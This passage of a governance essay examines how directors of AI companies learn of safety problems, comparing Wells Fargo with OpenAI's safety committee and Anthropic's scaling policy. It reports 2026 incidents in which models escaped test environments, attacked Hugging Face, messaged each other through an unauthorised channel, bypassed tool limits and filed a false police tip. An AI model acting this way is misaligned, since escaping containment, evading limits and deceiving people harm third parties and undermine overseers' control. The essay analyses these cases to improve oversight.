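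The OCC later reduced these penalties. In April 2025 it settled with the auditors for $100,000 from Julian and $50,000 from McLinko, which ended their appeal (OCC, 2025). According to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025), neither admitted the findings, and McLinko's lawyer said the agency had settled once it had to make its case in a federal court. According to Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025), a consent order replaced Russ Anderson's fine and ban that November. She paid no fine, though an OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that the agency had restricted her from working in banking and that its cases had all been "warranted and fully supported".

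Because the cases were settled, no appeals court reviewed the findings. The findings are more than allegations, since they followed a long hearing with sworn testimony and thousands of exhibits, but the OCC both brought the charges and made the final decision. Banking Dive linked the smaller fines in the settlements to a wider easing of penalties under the Trump administration, so they are weak evidence that the findings were wrong.

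### What carries over to AI safety reviews

Directors of an AI company could easily receive a figure like the 230. An executive might truthfully say that a safety panel had approved all twelve models submitted to it, even though staff had released three others without submitting them. As with Microsoft's test in India, someone would find the gap only by comparing the approvals with a complete list of releases. Directors could get that list from the person who keeps the release records, as Wells Fargo's risk committee could have got its totals from the head of Internal Investigations.

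Auditors could also narrow an audit of safety reviews without the board noticing. They might plan to examine whether a company resolved its reviewers' objections before release, then run short of time and check only that each review was signed. The result would still look like an audit of the review process. Directors can guard against this by asking what the auditors removed from their plan and who agreed to it.

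Measuring whether a safety review prevents harm is much harder. Wells Fargo had hundreds of cases each quarter and millions of customers it could ask, but an AI company may be trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened. If each model release carried a 14% chance of disaster, a company would still get through 20 releases without one about 5% of the time. Twenty releases without a disaster therefore cannot rule out a risk that most directors would consider intolerable.

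The company can also count how often testers get past a safeguard, or how often a review leads to a change in the model. These figures are useful, but they depend on how hard people look. Wells Fargo's dismissals fell after 2013, and misconduct probably did decline, but the Community Bank had also paused some of its monitoring that winter. Fewer safety incidents at an AI company could likewise mean safer models or less testing, so directors need to see the amount of testing alongside the number of incidents. They can demand an exact count of missed reviews, but they should expect any estimate of how much the reviews reduce the risk of a disaster to be a wide range, with an explanation of how the company arrived at it.

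## OpenAI's board safety committee and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit board has less control over the business than it had when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but since 2024 it has had a committee that deals only with safety and security and can stop a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them before the attack.

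### The board's veto

In December 2023, soon after Altman's return, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on the planned safeguards, the risk that would remain and any gaps in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reads both and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse that decision or order a different course.

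Directors can reverse only the decisions they know about. The framework promises the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board's safety committee, "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports from "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a delegate. The same leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without the group. The framework therefore names only one source of information for the committee, the executive whose decisions it oversees.

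The records should at least be better than they were in 2022. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that the advisory group receives and the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. If staff follow the policy, there should be documents to show a director who asks for them, as Toner did.

### A committee with Altman, then without him

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its members were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to oversee safety work that he also managed. Fortune (2024) wrote that his role might draw scrutiny because Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had just resigned and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

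OpenAI still listed Altman as a member of the committee when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer. In September 2024 Altman left and Kolter became chair. Members could then discuss Altman's reports without him in the room, which the directors of 2023 had done only in secret, but his departure did not give them a new source of information.

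### The 2025 memorandum

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a for-profit company with a public mission. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Members making these decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' profits. The scope of the right of approval is unclear because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the details. Not For Private Gain, a coalition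 of OpenAI's critics, noted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the resolution was not public.

The SSC's chair, Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. He can therefore compare what executives tell the company's board with what they tell the SSC. But if they tell neither about an incident, this clause gives him no right to information about it, and the memorandum does not expressly require executives to report incidents to the SSC.

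The committee could get more help from another clause, which requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and tools it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this right to get its own analysts, who would read test records directly.

There is no public sign that it has done so. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not announced any hires to support the SSC, whose members are all part-time directors. At the Musk trial, Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down its oversight role.

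The committee uses its veto. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee asks questions before a release, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why, so they can't tell whether it caught errors in what executives had told it.

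### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed on September 9, 2026. Christiano also joined the SSC. Any SSC member other than these two must therefore be a director of the company.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, one of them the SSC's chair. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's review of the first year, criticizes the Foundation for doing only the minimum, about six weeks before the deadline.

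Christiano is still an unusual choice for a company that wants an undemanding board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. A director with that background can read raw test results and notice what is missing, whereas most directors need someone to explain them. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he must recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

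The main problem with overlapping membership is divided loyalty. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed and conscientious directors could consistently separate their duties to the two bodies. It later counted six of the ten directors who served before Christiano as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked what would protect the Foundation's independence.

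The overlap helps keep directors informed, because a director who sits on both boards hears everything executives tell either one. But if executives give the company's board a wrong figure, the same directors will bring it to the SSC and may treat it as something they already know.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The attack happened during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had cut the models off from the internet and switched off certain safeguards, so that the results would show what the models could really do. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete the tests. OpenAI describes their actions as unintended.

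The dates below come mostly from Not For Private Gain, which compiled them from OpenAI's own disclosures and from news reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warn executives by email about poor monitoring during tests |
| May | A team notices that models in separate tests are exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a test and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
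| July 4–7 | The models crash an internal server; staff repair it and resume the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that it has suffered an attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The New York Times revealed the employees' warnings in September. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the version published by Business Standard, reports that the journalists had seen emails in which employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The article describes the warnings as "ignored", but the executives answered the emails, so it would be more exact to say that they read the warnings and chose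 not to act.

According to a summary accompanying The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more specific explanation from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

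Both accounts could be true, because executives who thought a model was fairly weak would have seen little reason to delay a test. The emails may also have been about different tests from the ones that went wrong. If they were about the same tests, the executives had underestimated the model after a written warning, and directors would want to know that.

OpenAI has since been fairly open about its mistakes. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI acknowledged in its report that it could have prevented the attack if it had responded to earlier signals. Constantin also writes that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the test run.

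### What the committee knew

The SSC presumably knew about the attack by July 21, because OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. What it knew before then is not public. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models, or whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

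What needs fixing depends on whether the committee heard in June that models were getting past their restrictions. If it did and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the danger, and better reporting would not have helped. If it heard nothing, executives or their staff decided on their own that the problem was too small for directors. The committee's papers and minutes from May to July would probably show which happened.

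Staff may have had no clear instruction to tell the SSC about safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, requires staff to present significant changes to the framework to the SSC. When a safety incident occurs, staff must notify "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires it, the authorities. The framework's section on incidents does not mention directors. OpenAI also has a more detailed incident response plan, which may mention them.

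The timing of the committee's decisions may also have mattered. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, but the delays Kolter described affected models being prepared for release. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model in routine testing. If the committee mostly hears about models when they are nearly ready for release, it would have had no occasion to ask about this one.

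Directors can't expect to hear about every oddity in a test, and staff could not have reported the danger in May because they did not grasp the significance of the messages they saw. But by June 27 they had connected the activity to a particular test and decided to let it continue. A simple rule would have brought that decision to the committee, such as requiring staff to report within a day whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it. That rule would not depend on anyone's opinion of how serious the case was, which OpenAI's staff misjudged.

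The committee would also have needed help to check such a report. About 1,200 copies of the models exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a director nearly 200 hours. Part-time directors without staff have to rely on someone else's summary, and the obvious people to write it are the managers who ran the tests.

A less visible statement, that OpenAI monitors its models, may have misled directors even if everyone was honest. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. It later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the software it uses to check models' reasoning for signs of trouble "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". According to its technical report, the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack. The statement was true of the products and some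 of the internal agents, but a director could easily have assumed that it was also true of the tests.

*OpenAI Report Card* reports that the attorney general of California, who negotiated the 2025 memorandum, is investigating the attack. In an investigation, he can obtain documents that OpenAI would not otherwise publish. In his ordinary supervision, though, he depends on OpenAI for information, much as the directors do. The memorandum entitles him to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, and he agreed to it "solely relying upon" information that OpenAI had asserted to be accurate.

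### A written rule that OpenAI had not finished

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply a rule whose compliance directors could have checked without technical knowledge. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff must halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The safeguards still did not exist when it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have done so.

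OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, tightened security for the rest and announced that it would rewrite the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards that it should have settled in advance. OpenAI can fairly reply that it made a real sacrifice by slowing down, and that nobody can specify every safeguard for a model that doesn't exist yet.

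The useful question for the SSC was which written standard allowed the training run to restart, and who had approved it. An executive could answer in a sentence and attach the document. If the standard was still a draft, the committee would at least know it was relying on management's judgement rather than the published policy.

### Robinson's resignation

OpenAI was also losing people who led its safety work. The head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the attack. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

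Robinson's criticism is general, and one person's view of a company's culture does not show that any report was wrong. But he was unusually well placed to compare what OpenAI knew about its models with what it wrote about them. A director who wanted to know whether the published reports omitted anything important could have asked him. Boards commonly interview departing senior staff, who have less to lose by being frank once they have resigned.

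### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, while METR and Redwood Research carried out an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

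OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three critics of the company. The critics add that OpenAI later repeated the charge in public without giving further evidence.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They say they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. Korbak had worked closely with METR while, they say, OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation. Balesni had been seeking an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents,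 and discussed the work with senior executives and board members.

Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message. She says she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a news story about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mention rumours about a shared "board-level memo", which they say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

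*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who share confidential material, and may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing that material or the people involved. The researchers are defending their reputations, and outsiders have no good way to decide between their account and the company's.

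The SSC can check most of the disputed points, because they should have left records. It could ask for the written policy on outside contacts as it stood on the relevant dates, the messages in which Balesni's managers approved his documents, and Wang's requests to the IT department. Board members would also know, without documents, whether Balesni discussed his work with them and, if so, what he told them.

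The committee also had a direct interest in the dismissals because it was responsible for overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the attack, and two of the three people dismissed had worked on that investigation. If executives dismissed the three without telling the committee first, it lost the chance to question them while they still had access to the evidence. The letter does not say whether the committee's members knew in advance.

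The researchers asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may deal with outside safety organisations. They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, the request for clear rules seems hard to refuse. Employees who can't tell which conversations could get them fired will probably avoid those that executives would dislike, including some with directors.

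### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's first reform was to monitor training more closely. By August 2026 it required new software to watch its most capable models throughout one stage of training. The software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and the monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. The company also planned to handle incidents centrally.

In September OpenAI disclosed several more incidents and set up a process for disclosing others. It had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Koch complains that OpenAI had withheld at least one incident for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

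Altman also said on September 12 that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". The dismissed researchers call this a public commitment and urge OpenAI to honour it. The words Koch quotes are weaker than a commitment, and the value of the access would depend partly on whether evaluators could choose which records to read. OpenAI accepted a broader obligation to work with an outside auditor or evaluator when it signed a White House accord later that month.

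On September 28, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain major training runs. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

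OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, goes further. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. With the first review, a reviewer could examine a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face much earlier, though not before its first tests. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That incident came two months after the attack, so the early reforms had not solved the problem. But OpenAI's response was much stronger than its decision in June to let a test continue.

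### What reaches directors without management's editing

These changes will probably make OpenAI's models safer to test. They do less to give directors information that executives have not written or selected.

OpenAI's staff decide what counts as an incident and how to describe it. Public disclosures reach directors at the same time as everyone else, so directors who learn of an incident from one are no better informed than the old board was about ChatGPT's launch.

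A safety case is also management's own argument, written by people who want the training run to continue, but it must contain specific claims. In a safety case for the July tests, management would have had to state whether monitoring was running, and anyone with access to the system's records could have checked. The committee would benefit only if it received the whole document, including staff objections, and had someone to test a few of the claims. With the new reviews, directors would likewise need to see the reviewers' signed decisions, not just hear that a model had passed.

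Each month, the new monitoring software could send the SSC the number of tests OpenAI ran and the number in which monitoring was switched on. These figures would be hard to play down. The first would have to come from the computers that run the tests, because the software can't count tests it isn't monitoring. A gap between the two would have revealed the problem behind the July attack without anyone having to admit to it.

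Outside evaluators come closest to an independent source. METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the attack the same day as OpenAI, so directors could compare the two. But OpenAI controlled what the evaluators could see, and it has since dismissed their main technical contact. In their letter, the researchers say they fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving evaluators less access. The SSC could guard against that by hiring the evaluators itself, agreeing with them on what they will examine, and receiving their findings before executives comment.

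Employees remain the other source, as they were for the test in India. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the policy, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating such reports and taking corrective action where it substantiates them. The framework does not mention passing the reports to the SSC. The two employees who warned about monitoring emailed executives, and nothing public suggests that their warnings went further. Kolter and Christiano could easily change this by telling safety staff that they may write to the committee directly, and by asking executives each quarter for every written warning they decided not to act on.

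## Anthropic: reporting breaches of its safety policy to directors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a written rule that employees' reports of safety breaches must reach its directors. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for its board committee. This section is about how well such rules are designed, and involves no allegation that an executive misled the board.

The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone make biological weapons. Anthropic first published it in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Under the policy, information goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel that elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic told the British government's 2023 AI safety summit that the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

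### How a risk report reaches the board

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Company specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Other employees, and usually outside experts, comment on weak methods and missing evidence.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Trust with their decision and the internal feedback.

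The feedback may be the most useful part for a director, because it can include objections that the report's writers play down in the final version. At Wells Fargo, executives argued over the dismissal figures before the meeting, and the risk committee saw only the final version. Anthropic has loosened its rule on feedback. In February 2026 it promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but under the current policy it promises only to ask for internal feedback, which could come from the writers' own teammates.

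Directors have a bigger role when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report, which gives them a stronger reason to ask for evidence.

### What happens to an employee's report

Employees who believe that Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can send the report to the RSO, but Anthropic must also let them choose an executive outside the RSO's chain of command. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the employee from retaliation.

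The February 2026 revision changed several of these rules. The earlier ones below come from the version that Anthropic adopted in May 2025.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the board and the Trust receive the risk assessment | Before Anthropic goes ahead with a release | Promptly after executives approve it |
| Who receives an employee's report | The RSO | The RSO or another recipient, including an executive outside the RSO's control |
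| Reports about the RSO | A procedure for passing them to a director | A director is among the recipients |
| What the board hears about breaches | Substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly updates on reports, whether substantiated or not |
| What the public hears | Periodic information about reports of possible breaches | Public notice of serious, substantiated cases, if Anthropic chooses |

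The new rule on quarterly updates is a clear improvement. Previously the RSO decided which cases were substantial enough for the board, and a manager can misjudge that in good faith, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026 when they let a suspicious test continue. Directors should now hear about weak complaints as well as strong ones, and can question why the company dismissed a complaint. But the policy entitles them only to updates about the reports, so they may still get someone else's summary instead of the reports themselves.

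Both versions require faster notice of serious cases. Under the current rule, Anthropic must tell the board promptly once it has substantiated a report involving a material safety risk. A serious report that investigators haven't resolved can wait for the next quarterly update.

The change in timing is a step backwards, because directors who receive an assessment before a release can object in time to stop it. Risk Reports also no longer accompany each release, although Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The board may well receive other briefings before releases, but this policy no longer guarantees them.

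The Trust has also lost a right to information. In 2023 Anthropic required the RSO to send the board and the Trust a quarterly report "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation". Since April 2026 the company has had to brief the Trust regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risks, but the policy doesn't list breaches among the subjects. The trustees could ask the directors they elected about breaches, but they might not know when there was one to ask about.

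### The lapses of October 2024

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024 and found that it had broken its own rules in four ways. Anthropic (2026) still lists them in its public log of changes to the policy:

- Staff finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works on its own, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first.
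- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

The late tests are probably the least important lapse, and Anthropic says the extra days produced better tests. The missing techniques matter more, because a model that performs below its ability in testing can look safer than it is.

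The safety margin matters for a similar reason. The 2023 policy required staff to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better methods, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to raise an alarm while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly avoided the alarm could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below that level. If the true margin were only threefold, the model could pass the dangerous level before its next test.

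Anthropic found these lapses in its own review and published them on October 15, 2024, along with a new version of the policy. It did not say when the directors had learned of them. The directors very probably knew by the time of publication, because the RSO had to give the board and the Trust a quarterly report on deficiencies, and the board had to approve the new policy.

Outsiders can check how Anthropic responded by comparing the two policies. The company extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It also acknowledged that it had no reliable way to predict the safety margin. These changes may be sensible, but they also made the rules easier to meet. Anthropic also said it needed to track its compliance better.

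Outsiders can't confirm that the tests were three days late, because the disclosure doesn't give their dates. They also can't tell whether it lists every lapse. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. A director could have checked that judgement by asking for the internal Capability Report, which Anthropic says disclosed the missing techniques.

### Outside review of the risk reports

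Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that the public version omits too much. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report.

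Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but it must consult the board and get the Trust's approval. In February, it only had to consult the Trust. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

The public version may omit trade secrets, personal details, dangerous information and anything that the law or a contract protects. The reviewer should see nearly everything, because Anthropic can withhold material from the reviewer only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. The reviewer can then tell the public whether the omissions were reasonable without revealing what was omitted. Since July, though, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers. If it does, there may be no reviewer able to notice that one section contradicts another.

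The bigger limitation is that the policy gives reviewers the report but not the records behind it. In a pilot report, for example, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. A reviewer could find such an argument convincing without knowing whether staff had carried out the tests as described. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, which could help if the reviewers ask for the original results.

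The timing also limits what directors can do with a review. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, so directors may wait more than a month for a second opinion on a decision that executives have already made. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before directors consider the report, and calls the practice an experiment.

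The policy also calls for an outside check about once a year on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This could catch missed deadlines like the one in 2024. The policy doesn't specify who receives the results. Sending them directly to the board would be an easy improvement.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

Staff can report a problem to directors only if someone has noticed it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

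Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Any update to the board for the two quarters that ended between January and August would have left the incident out, even if the person writing it was honest. Preparing for METR's review exposed the gap before METR had read any of the transcripts.

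Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate well how often the search misses one. If each had an independent 50% chance of being missed, the search would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting transcripts of known misbehaviour and counting how many the search finds. Its policy includes a plan to test its auditing methods in a broadly similar way.

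Less serious incidents became public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing data restrictions, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, which drew news coverage such as Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

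The sensitive form was a police tip form. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was dated July 18 and that the police marked it as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

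During those two months, nobody at Anthropic could have reported the tip to the board, because nobody had noticed it. Even an employee who had seen it might not have used the breach procedure, which covers violations of a policy on catastrophic risks. The model's instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, so submitting a false tip may have broken no written rule. Directors would have needed a separate rule requiring that unexpected actions on real websites be reported to them.

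Anthropic had already begun to improve its monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks a model, ends the task and alerts a person when the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. That software would probably not have caught the police tip, because the model was supposed to be using the web. After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

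### Who controls the information

Critics can object that these rules let executives control what directors learn. The chief executive and the RSO approve the Risk Report before the board sees it. The RSO also interprets unclear parts of the policy and is among those who receive reports of breaches, so an employee's complaint may reach the person who decided the practice was allowed. The RSO may also be a senior executive, who knows the work well but is hardly independent of it. When Anthropic disclosed its lapses in October 2024, the post was passing from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer.

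The February 2026 rewrite may also have left fewer breaches to report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. A director could have asked whether those safeguards were ready. Anthropic now sets many of its safety goals in a public roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments", so missing one is not a breach. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions, and that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle.

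Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that one developer cannot keep the overall risk low by itself. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its best answer on control of information is that many people can check the reports. It must show each complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns, and the Trust can call in an outside reviewer.

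Showing the report to 200 employees is a safeguard, because an executive would find it hard to claim that a test took place if some of those readers knew it had not. Those employees are less likely to notice an omission outside their own field, however. Anthropic has also reduced the number of people who see the full report. In February it promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, but they now receive a version with some redactions. The company said it made the change because some of the information was highly sensitive and its workforce was growing.

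Those employees also need a safe way to reach the board. The policy guarantees that a director will receive any report about the RSO, but not reports about the chief executive, who approves the same Risk Reports. An employee with a complaint like Toner's about Altman might have to take it to an executive who works for the chief executive. Anthropic's separate policy on reporting and retaliation, updated in February 2026, may cover this. If not, the company could let employees send any report directly to a director.

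## Internal audit and approval records: proposals for AI companies

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the safety reports that reach directors come from executives or need executives' approval first. Some researchers want AI companies to set up internal audit departments, which would test the company's safety work and report their findings to the board. To check a release decision, auditors would need a dated record of what a panel approved and who signed it. Without one, they would have to piece the decision together from emails and people's memories.

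### What auditors would look for

Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, thinks some weak safety practices will probably go unnoticed unless someone deliberately looks for them. For example, a company's staff may never have tested a model for some dangerous abilities, or the model may behave differently with real users than in the laboratory. The people who run the tests often helped to build the model and want to release it, so they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Most tests also measure only how a model behaves, not why, which would be a serious weakness if a model behaved well only because it had detected that it was being tested.

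Auditors could ask how staff chose the tests and compare them with other developers' tests. They could also attend the meetings where staff discuss results and challenge the more reassuring interpretations. Finally, they could try to predict later test results from earlier ones, which would show directors how far to trust such tests.

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Schuett worries about a "box-ticking mindset", in which staff comply on paper because taking the policy seriously might mean an expensive pause. He suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview people as well as read documents. A signed form doesn't show how carefully a panel considered a model before approving it.

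Directors would then have a better idea of which assurances to believe. Schuett gives the example of a board that thinks its safety policy is effective, unaware that the company never put parts of it into practice.

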